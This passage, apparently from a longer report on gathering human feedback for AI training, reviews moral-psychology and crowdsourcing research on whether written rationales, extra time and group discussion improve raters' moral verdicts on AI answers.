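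*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) tested the effect of reasons on moral verdicts more directly. Participants judged whether an act was acceptable in each of 48 dilemmas, which were 12 scenarios with four variants each. In two variants, a moral norm forbids the act, as the norm against killing does in the footbridge case. In the other two, a norm calls for the act because it would prevent harm. In each pair, the act does more good than harm in one variant and more harm than good in the other.

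This design makes it possible to measure separately how far verdicts depend on consequences (C) and on norms (N). The researchers fitted a statistical model, but its two main estimates come close to simple differences in approval:

C = (approval when benefits exceed costs) − (approval when costs exceed benefits)

N = [(approval when a norm calls for the act) − (approval when a norm forbids it)] / (1 − C)

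The formula divides by 1 − C because, in the model, norms can affect only the verdicts that consequences haven't settled. The model also has a third estimate, for a general preference for acting or not acting.

Some participants were told to follow their gut reaction. Others were told to think about reasons that would justify their answers.

| Experiment | Participants | N, gut reaction | N, reasons | C, gut reaction | C, reasons |
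|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 165 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 249 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 503 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Thinking about reasons raised sensitivity to norms in every experiment. It had no consistent effect on sensitivity to consequences, which rose slightly only in the second experiment. In the third experiment, another group was told to think about its intuitions and had an N of 0.59, so stopping to think without looking for reasons was apparently not enough to raise sensitivity to norms. The reasons group also did not spend significantly longer on the task. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research using this model, treats the finding as a challenge to the popular theory that rule-based verdicts come from emotion and cost–benefit verdicts from reflection.

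The effect is modest. In the third experiment, people who followed their gut approved of 71% of the acts that a norm called for and 26% of those that a norm forbade, a gap of 45 percentage points. Among people who thought about reasons, the gap was 50 points.

This shift, like any move towards deontological verdicts, is not necessarily an improvement. People who thought about reasons in the third experiment approved of fewer acts that broke a norm for the greater good (35% against 39%, a difference too small to be conclusive by itself). The measure cannot show whether that is progress, because someone who followed every norm whatever the consequences would get the highest possible N. If the partner in the phone case had taken an overdose, and her messages might show which pills she took, a rater who still insisted on her privacy would be sensitive to a norm but giving terrible advice. Better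 evidence of improvement would be a finding that thinking about reasons helps raters see when a norm should give way.

The experiments also leave open what kind of reasons produced the effect. Kara-Yakoubian (2025) points out in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* that the researchers didn't control which reasons people thought about. People may have looked for rules because rules are easy to cite. Participants also mostly thought about their reasons rather than writing them down. In the first two experiments, they explained only five of their 48 verdicts, after judging all of them. A rater who had to write a rationale for every comparison might behave differently, especially by the end of a long day.

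### The effect of an audience

Expecting an audience might also explain the results. Ng and colleagues told the reasons group that they would have to explain themselves at the end, and told the other groups that they wouldn't. Expecting an audience can change a judgement even if nobody mentions reasons.

In a 1999 review of research on this kind of accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that it makes people more self-critical under fairly specific conditions. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to justify it, and they shouldn't know what the audience wants to hear. It also helps if the audience cares how they reached the verdict, not just what it was. People who know the audience's view tend to move towards it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to look for ways to defend what they said.

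Paid raters often work under the less favourable conditions. They have read the company's guidelines, they may know which verdicts its reviewers have rejected, and they want to keep getting work. If raters believe that the company prefers warm answers, having to justify their verdicts could push them all towards the warmer answer. They would then agree more often without judging any better. A company could reduce this risk by hiding reviewers' preferences from raters and assessing whether a rationale addresses the case, regardless of which answer it supports.

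The order of the questions on the rating form matters too. A rater who chooses before explaining has already committed herself. Ng and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Stanley and colleagues in which people decided a moral dilemma and then evaluated reasons for or against their decision. They rarely changed their minds, even when all the reasons were against their decision. Asking raters for the main considerations on each side before they choose seems more promising, but the failure of one order doesn't show that the other works.

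### Reasons that follow the verdict

Many psychologists doubt that the reasons people give for their verdicts produced them. Jonathan Haidt argues, in an influential account, that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions and that reasoning mostly justifies them afterwards. If that is right, a developer may learn very little from a rater's rationale about why the rater chose the warm answer.

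To test this, researchers need to know what affected a verdict without relying on what people say about it. *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) used 18 matched pairs of stories to find this out. In one pair, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man in front of a runaway boxcar so that his body will slow it and save five people, while Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man onto that track. One man dies and five live in both stories, but Evan uses the man's death as a means. Other pairs compared harm by action with harm by omission (Jeff fails to pull a lever that would stop the man from falling), or harm with and without physical contact (Frank pushes the man himself).

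People judged harm by action, harm as a means and harm by contact more harshly than the alternatives. The difference was statistically significant in 17 of the 18 pairs of stories. The researchers then showed people two stories side by side, reminded them which one they had judged more harshly, and asked why.

Participants named a difference that could account for the verdicts in 81% of explanations for action and omission, 60% for physical contact, and only 32% for harm as a means. In the remaining cases, they often said they weren't sure, denied that there was any moral difference, or invented facts that weren't in the story. A quarter of the participants had studied moral philosophy, so most other groups would probably do no better.

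This doesn't show that the unexplained verdicts were bad. Many philosophers think it is worse to use a death as a means than to cause it as a side effect, and they have spent decades trying to say exactly why. A rater could be sensitive to something important that she can't put into words. If her rationale has to be convincing, she may drop the verdict for one that is easier to defend.

Asking for written reasons may lead raters to drop judgements they can't justify, which would sometimes be good. Some participants recognised that physical contact had affected their judgement and then rejected that influence. One wrote that the view was "hard to justify now". Writing down the reason had exposed an influence this person didn't endorse, which is what written rationales are supposed to do. But the same pressure to justify could weaken harm-as-a-means judgements, which people also struggled to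 explain. So rationales may favour considerations that are easy to state, even when others matter more.

Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler found a similar result outside morality in 1991, when they had students taste and rate strawberry jams. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam gave ratings that matched expert ratings less closely than those of students who just tasted them. The usual explanation is that people focus on whatever is easy to describe, such as lumpiness, and then adjust their preferences to fit. Raters could likewise base their verdicts on an answer's length or politeness. Moral questions differ from jam in that reasons can bear on the correct verdict, so the experiment suggests a risk but isn't enough to predict that writing down reasons would make moral verdicts worse.

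Choice-blindness experiments show that reasons given after the fact can be convincing. In Lars Hall and Petter Johansson's version, people fill in a questionnaire about moral issues, and the experimenters secretly reverse some of the statements they answered. Many people don't notice when they read their answers back, and some argue fluently for the opposite of what they originally said. A rater who did this would write a rationale that looked thoughtful but had nothing to do with how she reached her verdict.

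### The dispute over the siblings

The most famous evidence for after-the-fact reasoning is weaker than it looks. Haidt and colleagues interviewed people about a story in which a brother and sister have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. At first, 20% of people said that this was OK. The interviewer countered objections by pointing out that nobody had been harmed. By the end, 32% said it was OK, and the rest still did not, often without being able to say why. Haidt called this "moral dumbfounding".

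Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that people had reasons but felt unable to use them. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable the story was, from 0 to 100. On average, the students gave about 25 to the claim that the siblings' relationship would not suffer, and 20 to the claim that neither the siblings nor anyone close to them would face bad consequences.

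They then repeated the interview with 28 other students, of whom 21 disapproved. None of those who heard the counterargument changed their minds. The 21 picked an average of two reasons from a list of possible harms before the counterargument, and almost none afterwards. Fifteen said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt that it was wrong. By Haidt's criteria they were dumbfounded, yet all 21 still believed that the siblings' actions would have bad consequences. When the researchers asked the students who had contradicted themselves to explain, most said that they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume no harm.

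Ten students had also objected that incest breaks a moral rule, which has nothing to do with whether anyone was harmed. Seven of them then said they had no strong reason. The interviewer's emphasis on harm had apparently convinced them that a rule didn't count. These are small groups of students, but a rating form could plausibly have the same effect. If its only question is whether an answer is "harmful", a rater who thinks the answer is dishonest may not say so, and a reviewer might conclude that she had no reason for her verdict.

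*A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) offers a different defence of the people in these interviews. It argues that people can accept that no harm occurred and still condemn the siblings for taking a risk, as they would condemn a drunk driver who got home safely. In one experiment, some participants read three ways a similar encounter between cousins could have caused harm, and others read three irrelevant ways it could have gone differently. The first group rated the act as more wrong (5.04 against 4.57 on a seven-point scale). So reasons that people read before judging can change their verdicts a little. The experiment doesn't show whether the harsher verdicts were better, and it gave participants reasons only for condemning the act.

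Their explanation also has a difficulty, which they partly acknowledge. If risk is what bothers people about the siblings, it should bother them elsewhere, but hardly anyone condemns driving sober to the shops, which also imposes some risk on other people. *Reasons or Rationalisations* reports that few participants consistently applied, articulated and endorsed reasons based on harm, and that some dumbfounding remained. Checking for consistency is a fair test, because someone who holds a principle should apply it in more than one case. But people often apply their principles inconsistently, and this doesn't prove that the principles had no influence.

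The matched-pair experiments seem more informative for judging rationales than the sibling interviews. In the interviews, nobody knows for certain why people disapproved, so researchers can keep disputing whether the stated reason was the real one. Cushman and colleagues first established which difference between two stories had changed the verdict, then asked people to explain the change.

### Using rationales to check verdicts

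Even an after-the-fact reason can help someone else find an error. In the web-search experiments, one worker labelled a page "Definitely Not Relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, but the excerpt he copied from it described dogs that needed new homes. A reviewer spotted the mismatch and corrected the label. Kutlu and colleagues report that reviewers fixed 82% of the first workers' errors and added no new ones. Combining the first worker's verdict with those of four reviewers gave 96% accuracy, compared with 92% for five workers who each supplied their own excerpt.

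Reviewers of moral rationales could catch similar slips. If a rater prefers the warm answer "because she gave him her passcode", a reviewer can check the conversation and see that the user never said so. But the reviewer may have no similar way to check the claim that a worried man deserves the truth, and a well-written rationale could lead the reviewer to accept a mistake. Raters who exchange reasons face the same risk. A second reader is therefore most useful for the parts of a moral verdict that depend on facts in the conversation.

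Checking rationales against one another is riskier. Kutlu and colleagues discarded verdicts whose excerpts had little in common with other workers' excerpts, and this raised the accuracy of a five-person majority from 92% to 96%. But they also report that the same method lowered accuracy in a later study. For moral feedback, it would have the same flaw as dropping outlying scores, because the rationale that differs from the rest may come from the only rater who thought about the partner.

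A better check is to test the rationale with a matched pair of cases that differ only in the reason the rater cited. If a rater cites the partner's lack of consent but gives the same verdict when the couple have agreed to read each other's messages, something else probably influenced her.

### Using rationales as training data

Zaidan and colleagues originally collected rationales to help a model learn to classify film reviews, not to improve human judgement. A review might contain hundreds of words, and a model trained only on whether the review is positive has to infer which words made it so. Highlighting the phrases that support the verdict narrows the search. Their annotators were a researcher and two students whom they trusted, and they didn't test whether highlighting made the verdicts more accurate.

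Reward models have the same guessing problem when raters choose the plain answer for different reasons. Written explanations could help a model distinguish these reasons, and some developers already collect them. Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset, for instance, includes raters' written justifications for their preferences. Publishing the reasons makes the dataset easier to inspect, but it doesn't show what the raters would have chosen if they hadn't been asked to explain.

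The benefit depends on the reasons being accurate. A rater who preferred the warm answer for its tone might write that it "supports the user's autonomy", because that sounds more serious. A model trained on her words would learn to connect autonomy with advice to read someone else's messages. Raters who agree on a verdict may also give different reasons, as Machidon and colleagues' annotators did. Matched pairs in the training data don't depend on explanations, because the verdicts alone show whether consent matters.

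## Does more time lead to better moral judgement?

Ng and colleagues changed people's verdicts by telling them to think about reasons, and those people didn't take significantly longer than the ones who followed their gut. Conversely, a rater could spend three extra minutes on the phone question without thinking about the partner. So the effect of more time probably depends a lot on how a company provides it.

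The simplest way to give raters more time is to raise or remove the time limit for each comparison. Raters may not use the extra time, and those paid per comparison lose money if they do. A forced delay, where the form accepts no answer for the first two minutes, stops raters from rushing, but they may spend the wait looking at their phones. The company can also instruct raters to reflect before answering, which leaves them to decide how long to take.

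Experiments sometimes combine extra time with encouragement to deliberate. The second experiment in *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (508 participants) delayed some people's decisions about punishment and also encouraged them to deliberate while they waited. If those people decided differently from the rest, the cause could be the wait, the encouragement or both.

### Hurrying people through dilemmas

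Most of the relevant experiments compare hurried people with unhurried ones to test the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory that slower reasoning about costs and benefits sometimes overrides a quick emotional reaction against harming someone. If the theory is right, hurried people should approve less often of sacrificing one person to save others, especially in cases like the footbridge dilemma, where someone has to use force on the victim.

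In *Time and moral judgment*, Suter and Hertwig (2011) gave ten sacrificial dilemmas to 67 psychology students in Basel. Half of the students had at most eight seconds to answer after reading each dilemma, and the other half had to wait three minutes. In a second experiment, 80 students had no time limit or required delay, but were told either to answer quickly and intuitively or to deliberate for as long as they wanted. In both experiments, the hurried students approved of fewer sacrifices in the three dilemmas where someone directly harms a person as a means, for example by throwing a passenger out of an overloaded lifeboat. Haste made no significant difference in the other seven.

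Another 34 students spent three minutes on a distracting task and then answered by intuition. They approved of the sacrifices as often as the students who had spent three minutes deliberating. Suter and Hertwig suggest that unconscious thought during the task may have had the same effect as deliberation. Alternatively, the eight-second limit may have pushed people away from what they would normally say, and conscious deliberation may have added nothing.

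Cummins and Cummins (2012), in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, pointed out that Suter and Hertwig's students could have made up their minds while they were still reading, so they had the text scroll past a few lines at a time. They tested 189 students and gave some of them an average of 4.4 seconds to answer, plus two more after a warning. The students with limited time also approved of fewer sacrifices, but the pattern across dilemmas was different. Approval fell from 54% to 39% where the harm was a side effect and nobody used force, and it fell less where someone used force on purpose, which is the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts.

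Hurried people might also say "no" more often, whatever the question. So in a second experiment, with 65 students, Cummins and Cummins asked half of them whether it was appropriate to *refuse* to act, which made "no" the utilitarian answer. Each student answered within six seconds and then again without a time limit. On the hardest dilemmas, which people answered slowly and disagreed about, the second answers were more utilitarian under both wordings, so a habit of saying "no" can't explain the result.

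The largest of these experiments, by contrast, found no clear effect of time pressure. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) tested about 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. They varied response time for 1,102 of them and gave the others a tiring or distracting task. One group had to answer each of four dilemmas within 35 seconds, and the other had to wait at least that long. Overall, the hurried group gave 48.6% utilitarian answers and the delayed group 45.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants also chose between keeping a small sum of real money and giving it to charity, and time pressure made no significant difference there either.

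*Pulling the lever in a hurry* (Del Popolo Cristaldi et al., 2024) compared an eight-second limit with unlimited time and found no difference between the groups. It analysed data from only 53 people, each of whom judged 60 dilemmas, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The table covers only dilemmas in which someone directly harms a person as a means of saving others. Greene's theory predicts the clearest effect in these dilemmas.

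| Experiment | People | Hurried group | Unhurried group | Approved, hurried | Approved, unhurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suter and Hertwig, first | 67 | 8-second limit | 3-minute wait | 48% | 69% |
| Suter and Hertwig, second | 80 | Told to be quick | Told to deliberate | 50% | 68% |
| Tinghög and colleagues, lifeboat | 1,102 | 35-second limit | 35-second wait | 46% | 51% |
| Tinghög and colleagues, footbridge | 1,102 | 35-second limit | 35-second wait | 25% | 15% |
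| Del Popolo Cristaldi and colleagues | 53 | 8-second limit | No limit | 22% | 22% |

The footbridge row differs from the others. In that experiment, hurried people apparently had to both read the dilemma, which is about 120 words long, and answer it within the 35 seconds. Some may have skimmed the part about pushing a man and answered as if they only had to pull a lever. If this guess is right, the haste affected what people read more than how they reasoned.

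Bago and De Neys (2019) used a two-response method. Participants first answered a question under time pressure while doing another task that took up their attention, then answered it again without the time limit or the extra task. According to the course notes *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement*, in the vast majority of cases where someone's final answer was utilitarian, their hurried answer had been utilitarian too. People rarely corrected themselves. The method may somewhat understate the effect of extra time, because people may be reluctant to contradict an answer they have just given.

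The same notes describe two more results that are hard to reconcile. Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo (2020) found that limiting people's time made them *more* utilitarian. Vega and colleagues (2021) found that faster answers tended to be deontological in their first study but utilitarian in their second, even though the second was partly an attempt to replicate the first. After more than a decade of experiments, it is still hard to say whether answering quickly makes people more or less utilitarian.

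### A lean is not an improvement

The direction of the effect matters less to a company training raters than it might seem, because people don't agree that either kind of verdict is correct. The experimenters wanted to know which mental processes produce the verdicts, and didn't claim to measure their quality.

It would be more informative to test whether extra time makes people more responsive to morally relevant features. *Decision conflict drives reaction times and utilitarian responses in sacrificial dilemmas* (Rosas, Bermúdez and Aguilar-Pardo, 2019) used scenarios with different reasons for killing one person. In one, the death would save five people. In others, it would save 100,000, or the victim was going to die anyway, or the victim was threatening five innocent people. Approval rose as the reasons got stronger. If hurried people responded less to these differences than unhurried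 people, that would be decent evidence that haste makes judgement worse, at least for anyone who thinks it matters whether an act saves five people or 100,000.

The little evidence on whether more time improves moral judgement is mostly negative. According to *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement*, Białek and De Neys (2017) found that time pressure and a distracting task didn't seem to change how much people considered an act's outcomes. Gawronski and colleagues (2017), who used the same kind of statistical model as Ng and colleagues, found that a distracting task strengthened people's general preference for doing nothing but didn't change their sensitivity to consequences.

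That last finding is about distraction, but if haste has the same effect, it could make a hurried rater's judgement look better than it is. A rater who prefers inaction would answer the phone question by choosing not to look, and would appear to respect the partner's privacy. She would choose the same answer in the overdose version, where looking might save the partner's life. Only the second case would reveal that she wasn't weighing the reasons for and against looking.

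### Does time help people tell a strong argument from a weak one?

One experiment in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012) comes much closer to measuring discernment. Participants read Haidt's story about the siblings and an argument that what the siblings did was acceptable, then rated how acceptable the siblings' actions were.

Some participants read a strong argument that disgust at incest probably evolved because inbreeding produces unhealthy children, and that it is therefore no reason to condemn these siblings, who used contraception. Others read a weak argument, roughly that the siblings' lovemaking adds to the amount of love in the world. Within each group, some people answered straight away and others first had two minutes to think.

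This design can separate discernment from mere persuasion. If two minutes of thought just made people more lenient, ratings would rise after both arguments. If people simply preferred the strong argument, ratings would differ by the same amount with or without the wait. The relevant quantity is the change in that difference:

gain from time = (strong − weak, after two minutes) − (strong − weak, straight away)

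Here "strong" and "weak" stand for the average ratings given by people who read the strong and weak arguments. Suppose, using invented numbers on a seven-point scale, people who answer straight away give an average of 3 after either argument. If those who wait give 4 after the strong argument and 3 after the weak one, the gain is 1. If they give 4 after both, the gain is 0, because waiting made them more approving but no better at telling the strong argument from the weak one.

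Paxton and colleagues reported that a strong argument persuaded people more than a weak one, but only when they had time to reflect. If this result were reliable, it would be the best reason to slow raters down, because it concerns how people respond to arguments and doesn't depend on whether utilitarian verdicts are better.

This finding did not replicate. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), which has the same main title as the original paper, reports two preregistered repeats of the experiment with Czech students and larger samples.

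| Czech replication | Students | Effect of two minutes | Effect of argument strength | Did time change the effect of strength? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 347 | None found | None found | No |
| Second | 717 | None found | Very small | No |

The researchers conclude that the effect either doesn't exist or depends on something about the setting or the participants. In the first replication, the strong argument was no more persuasive than the weak one even after two minutes, so perhaps these students didn't find it any stronger. If so, there was no difference for the wait to enlarge. The second replication is stronger evidence against the effect, because the strong argument was somewhat more persuasive there, and two minutes of thought did not noticeably increase its advantage. But detecting a change in a small effect generally takes many more people than detecting the effect itself, so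 time could still produce a very small gain. A company should hesitate to pay for a gain that small.

Even a successful result would have had a limitation, because both arguments were for accepting the act and being persuaded always meant becoming more approving. Someone who doubted that the siblings would come to no harm, as most of Royzman and colleagues' students did, could think carefully about the strong argument and reasonably reject it, but her response would look the same as that of someone who hadn't followed it. A fairer test would also include strong and weak arguments for condemning the act.

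Paxton and colleagues' first experiment was less relevant to discernment, and its result has held up no better. The experiment used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers, to try to put people in a reflective mood. (In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.) People who took the test before judging sacrificial dilemmas gave more utilitarian answers.

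FORRT's online atlas of replications lists two failed attempts to replicate *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*. Boyce and colleagues (2023) gave people the test first and found no shift towards utilitarian answers. Cova and colleagues (2018), who repeated well-known studies in experimental philosophy, also failed to replicate the result by the criterion they had set in advance.

### Longer reflection

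Two minutes may be too short. In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier studies gave deliberation little opportunity to have an effect, because they used minimal prompts, artificial stories and periods of minutes or hours. They followed 137 Princeton students through a semester of introductory moral philosophy, along with 62 students who weren't taking the course. At the start and the end, the students judged controversies such as eating meat, abortion and the death penalty, and reported how much they relied on intuition and on deliberation for each judgement.

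The philosophy students' views changed by about a quarter of a point more than the others' on a seven-point scale. They also said they relied more on deliberation and less on intuition, and they became more confident. But the students whose views changed most had come to trust their intuitions less. Relying more on deliberation was associated with greater confidence but had no detectable link with changes in view.

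The students chose their own courses and reported on their own thinking, so this is weak evidence about causes. The course also gave them readings, counterarguments and discussions, which a rater with an extra ten minutes doesn't get. And a changed view isn't necessarily a better one. Still, the pattern suggests that a rater who deliberates longer without anything new to consider may just become surer of her first verdict. On the *HelpSteer2-Preference* scale, she might change a hesitant −1 for the warm answer to a firm −3.

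Reflection can also lower agreement. In *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments* (2023), Michael Kurschilgen had people choose how to divide money in a laboratory experiment. He asked some of them to state beforehand what they thought was right, without knowing which position they would end up in. This made their choices more polarised, and their stated moral opinions were even further apart. Some people care most about equal shares and others about the largest total, and thinking about what was right apparently led each group to act more consistently on its own ideal.

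A company that judged its raters by agreement would count this as damage. But suppose some raters choose the plain answer to the phone question out of habit, then decide on reflection that a suspicious partner is entitled to look. If they would still think so a month later, the company now knows more accurately what its raters believe. Kurschilgen's experiment can't show whether their new answer is morally better, because neither equality nor efficiency is the agreed right answer to how people should divide money.

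### Time and accuracy where there is a right answer

Time seems to help with some questions that have known answers. To check that time pressure made people less careful, Tinghög and colleagues offered a choice between two bowls of jellybeans, where drawing a coloured bean would win a prize. One bowl held 100 beans, 9% of them coloured, and the other held ten, 10% of them coloured. The small bowl gave better odds, but the large one held more winning beans and looked more attractive. Under a seven-second limit, 33.8% of people chose the large bowl, compared with 18.3% of those who had to wait 20 seconds.

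Extra time is unusually helpful on the jellybean question because everything a person needs, including the percentages, is on the screen, and a few seconds of thought are enough to correct a misleading first impression. Extra time can sometimes help with a moral comparison in the same way. The warm answer makes a good first impression, and a rater who pauses may notice that it never mentions the partner. But she has to think of the partner herself, because nothing on the screen shows what the answer leaves out.

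Time and accuracy are less closely connected in labelling tasks. In a study where 1,960 crowdworkers labelled emotions in faces, the methods that took longer were not the most accurate. The methods also differed in other ways, so the extra time may still have helped, but a company can't choose a method by how long it takes. Similarly, in Kutlu and colleagues' web-search experiments, experienced workers were much more accurate with excerpts but hardly any slower.

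The most useful experiment would give raters different amounts of time with the same AI answers and check their moral verdicts against an independent standard, but nobody seems to have published one. The sacrificial dilemma studies are a poor substitute in one important respect. The dilemmas are short, and the people judging them had usually read them in full, whereas a rater comparing AI answers often has much more to read.

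### What a longer budget can fix

Suppose the phone question takes 60 words and each answer runs to 300. At a fairly typical 240 words a minute, reading the question and two answers takes two minutes and 45 seconds. A rater with a 90-second limit can read only the question and the first answer, so she has to skim the second or guess. InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine answers at once, and reading the question and nine 300-word answers would take about eleven and a half minutes.

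Hiring more raters doesn't make up for unread text. Suppose the second answer has a warm, appealing opening, and its flaw is in the last paragraph. In this example, with invented numbers, each hurried rater picks the better answer only 40% of the time because most never reach the flaw. As in the politeness example, a majority of three such raters does even worse, at about 35%. If a single rater with four minutes picks the better answer 70% of the time, she is right twice as often as the majority of three, and uses less paid time than their combined four and a half minutes. If the hurried raters were instead making unrelated slips, hiring more of them could be a better use of the money.

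So a sensible minimum is enough time to read everything and think about it a little. It is much less certain that more time than that helps. Of the three raters who chose the warm answer earlier, only Ann, who skimmed, has an obvious use for more time. Ben might notice that he had assumed the couple share their passcodes, but he still couldn't find out whether they do. Carla might well spend another ten minutes finding better arguments for the view she already holds.

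Removing the time limit may not make raters think for much longer. Suter and Hertwig's students could deliberate for as long as they liked in the second experiment, and took 12 seconds on average. Del Popolo Cristaldi and colleagues' unhurried group took nine or ten seconds, and Cummins and Cummins's averaged between three and eight, depending on the dilemma. These participants were volunteers or students with little reason to rush. A paid rater with a queue of comparisons would probably take even less time. A forced delay would prevent quick answers, but the Czech replications, in which students had two minutes to think, are a reason not to expect much from the delay alone.

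Response times can identify raters who answered too quickly to have read the case, since nobody can read 660 words in ten seconds. Beyond the time needed for reading, though, a slow verdict may mostly show that the rater was torn. In a laboratory study of 80 students in Bogotá, Rosas and colleagues found no overall link between how long people took and how utilitarian their answers were. In the scenario with the weakest reason to kill, people who approved more of the killing tended to take longer. In the scenario where the victim was threatening others, people who approved less tended to take longer. Slow verdicts therefore often went against the answer the scenario favoured. A company that discarded slow verdicts as signs of confusion would lose some dissenters, but it would be rewarding hesitation if it gave those verdicts extra weight.

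## Does discussion among raters find better answers or only common ones?

In deliberation, raters exchange reasons and may then revise their verdicts. The main hope is that one rater will raise something another missed. Ten extra minutes with the phone question may not help a rater who never thinks of the sleeping partner, but another rater could mention the partner in one sentence. The worry is that a rater will give up a sound verdict because two people disagree with her and she wants to get on with her queue. The company sees only that its raters now agree in both cases, so it can't tell from their agreement whether the discussion improved their verdicts.

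### A discussion step by step

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, had 316 crowdworkers follow a procedure meant to encourage persuasion and discourage conformity. It took about an hour of work, spread over an afternoon:

1. Each worker labels ten texts alone, highlights the words that support each label and says how confident she is.
2. Software finds texts on which workers disagree and forms groups of three, with two workers on one side and one on the other.
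3. The group discusses the text in a chat window, under pseudonyms such as "Joyful Joliot". An hour later the workers return, read the comments and each add at least one more.
4. Each worker privately picks a label again or marks the case "irresolvable". Nobody sees the others' final choices until everyone has chosen.

The first step, recording a verdict before discussion, matters because the first person to speak tends to set the starting point. If raters talk before they judge, some may never form a view of their own, and three verdicts may reflect only one person's opinion. Recording the first verdict also lets the company see what the discussion changed. The drawback is that the worker has already committed herself to an answer, as with rationales written after the choice. Pseudonyms probably help a little, since a worker who changes her mind doesn't lose face with anyone who knows her.

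The final vote is private because some raters give in during discussion without being convinced. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people often went along with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, but did so much less when they could write their answers privately. A rater who says "fine, the warm one" to end an argument can still vote for the plain answer afterwards, and the reward model should be trained on that private vote.

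Pay can undo some of this protection. Schaekermann and colleagues offered a 50-cent bonus for each case where every group member voted for the right answer. A worker who kept disagreeing with the other two could not earn the bonus even if she was right, but she could earn it by joining them if they were right. Paying each worker based on her own final answer would be safer.

### Two routes to a unanimous group

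Suppose three raters judge a pair of answers independently and then talk until they all agree. In one simple model, the majority always wins. In another, a single rater with the right answer always persuades the others. These give very different results (the numbers are invented):

| Chance that each rater is right at first | Groups right if the majority wins | Groups right if the right answer wins |
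|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 10% | 3% | 27% |

Every group in the table ends up unanimous, but accuracy ranges from 3% to 97%. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin found that real groups come close to the second model when a member can demonstrate that she is right, as with a maths problem. On matters of judgement, groups behave more like the first model.

In the phone question, a rater can demonstrate that the user never said his partner gave him the passcode, because the others can reread the message. But she has no similar way to show them how much his suspicion should count against his partner's privacy.

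The bottom row matches the subtle pairs under the politeness guideline, where each rater had a 10% chance of choosing the better answer. In 73% of those pairs, all three raters would choose the flawed answer. If raters discussed only the cases they disagreed on, they would never discuss these pairs, so most of the errors would remain even if the discussion were perfectly rational. A company could address this by having raters also discuss some unanimous cases, with one rater assigned to argue for the answer nobody chose.

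### Tasks with known answers

Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018), in *Cicero*, tested discussion on a task with an answer key. Workers decided whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a place. The official rules make fine distinctions. For instance, workers may assume that a government minister lives in the country she serves, but not that a mayor lives in the city she runs. The researchers taught workers five such rules, each with a short name they could cite in an argument, and trained them to recognise a good justification. Workers who passed a test then discussed disputed sentences in pairs.

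The researchers compared discussion with the one-shot method of Drapeau and colleagues, in which a worker reads one written argument for the opposite answer and reconsiders alone. Discussion raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the one-shot method. The samples were small, with 38 workers in the discussion groups and 12 in the comparison, but the difference was statistically significant.

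Live discussion was also far slower, taking an average of 225 seconds of a worker's time per discussion, including waiting for replies, compared with 14 seconds for reading and reconsidering in the one-shot method. For the average worker, this added up to about 29 minutes for discussion and less than four for the one-shot method. Discussion produced about two and a half times the gain but took more than seven times as long. It isn't clear that either is the best use of a fixed budget, since Kutlu and colleagues and Schaekermann and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the one-shot method beat independent labelling at equal cost.

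Chen and colleagues also used a word puzzle based on the board game Codenames. Players must find the one word that relates to a positive clue but to none of the negative clues. In a practice question, the options were "business", "card" and "knot", the positive clues were "suit" and "tie", and the negative clues were "corporation" and "speed". "Card" is right, because "business" goes with "corporation" and a knot is a unit of speed. The accuracy of the twelve workers rose from 66.7% to 98.8%.

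That result is impressive, but the puzzle is close to ideal for discussion. The researchers had checked that each question had one best answer, and anyone who found it could show why the others failed. Workers also averaged six discussions across seven questions, so good arguments could spread. One worker told a partner that he too had first chosen "window", until an earlier partner explained the case for "bridge". A persuasive but bad argument could spread in the same way. After several discussions, the workers' answers are also no longer independent, which makes a majority vote less useful.

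Schaekermann and colleagues used the same kind of question about people and places, and tested which part of the procedure helped. One comparison group only judged the cases again. Another saw how the other group members had voted before judging again, but had no discussion. Only the workers who discussed their reasons became significantly more accurate. The comparison groups had 24 and 26 people, so the study could have missed a small benefit in either, but the result suggests that workers were responding to arguments and not just to being outnumbered.

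The improvement looks much smaller across the whole dataset. Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025) reanalysed it in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* and found that accuracy rose only from 47.2% to 48.9%. They used a different measure and a different set of labels, including some that had caused too little disagreement to need discussion, so the two results are compatible. A company that wants a better dataset should consider both results.

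Some groups also agreed on wrong answers. This was more likely when members thought the case needed expertise they lacked. It was less likely when they blamed missing context, perhaps because the instructions told workers not to guess at anything the sentence left out and someone in the group could point this out. Surprisingly, groups whose members contributed equally were less likely to settle on the right answer than groups in which one person did most of the writing, possibly because that person was explaining a rule to the others.

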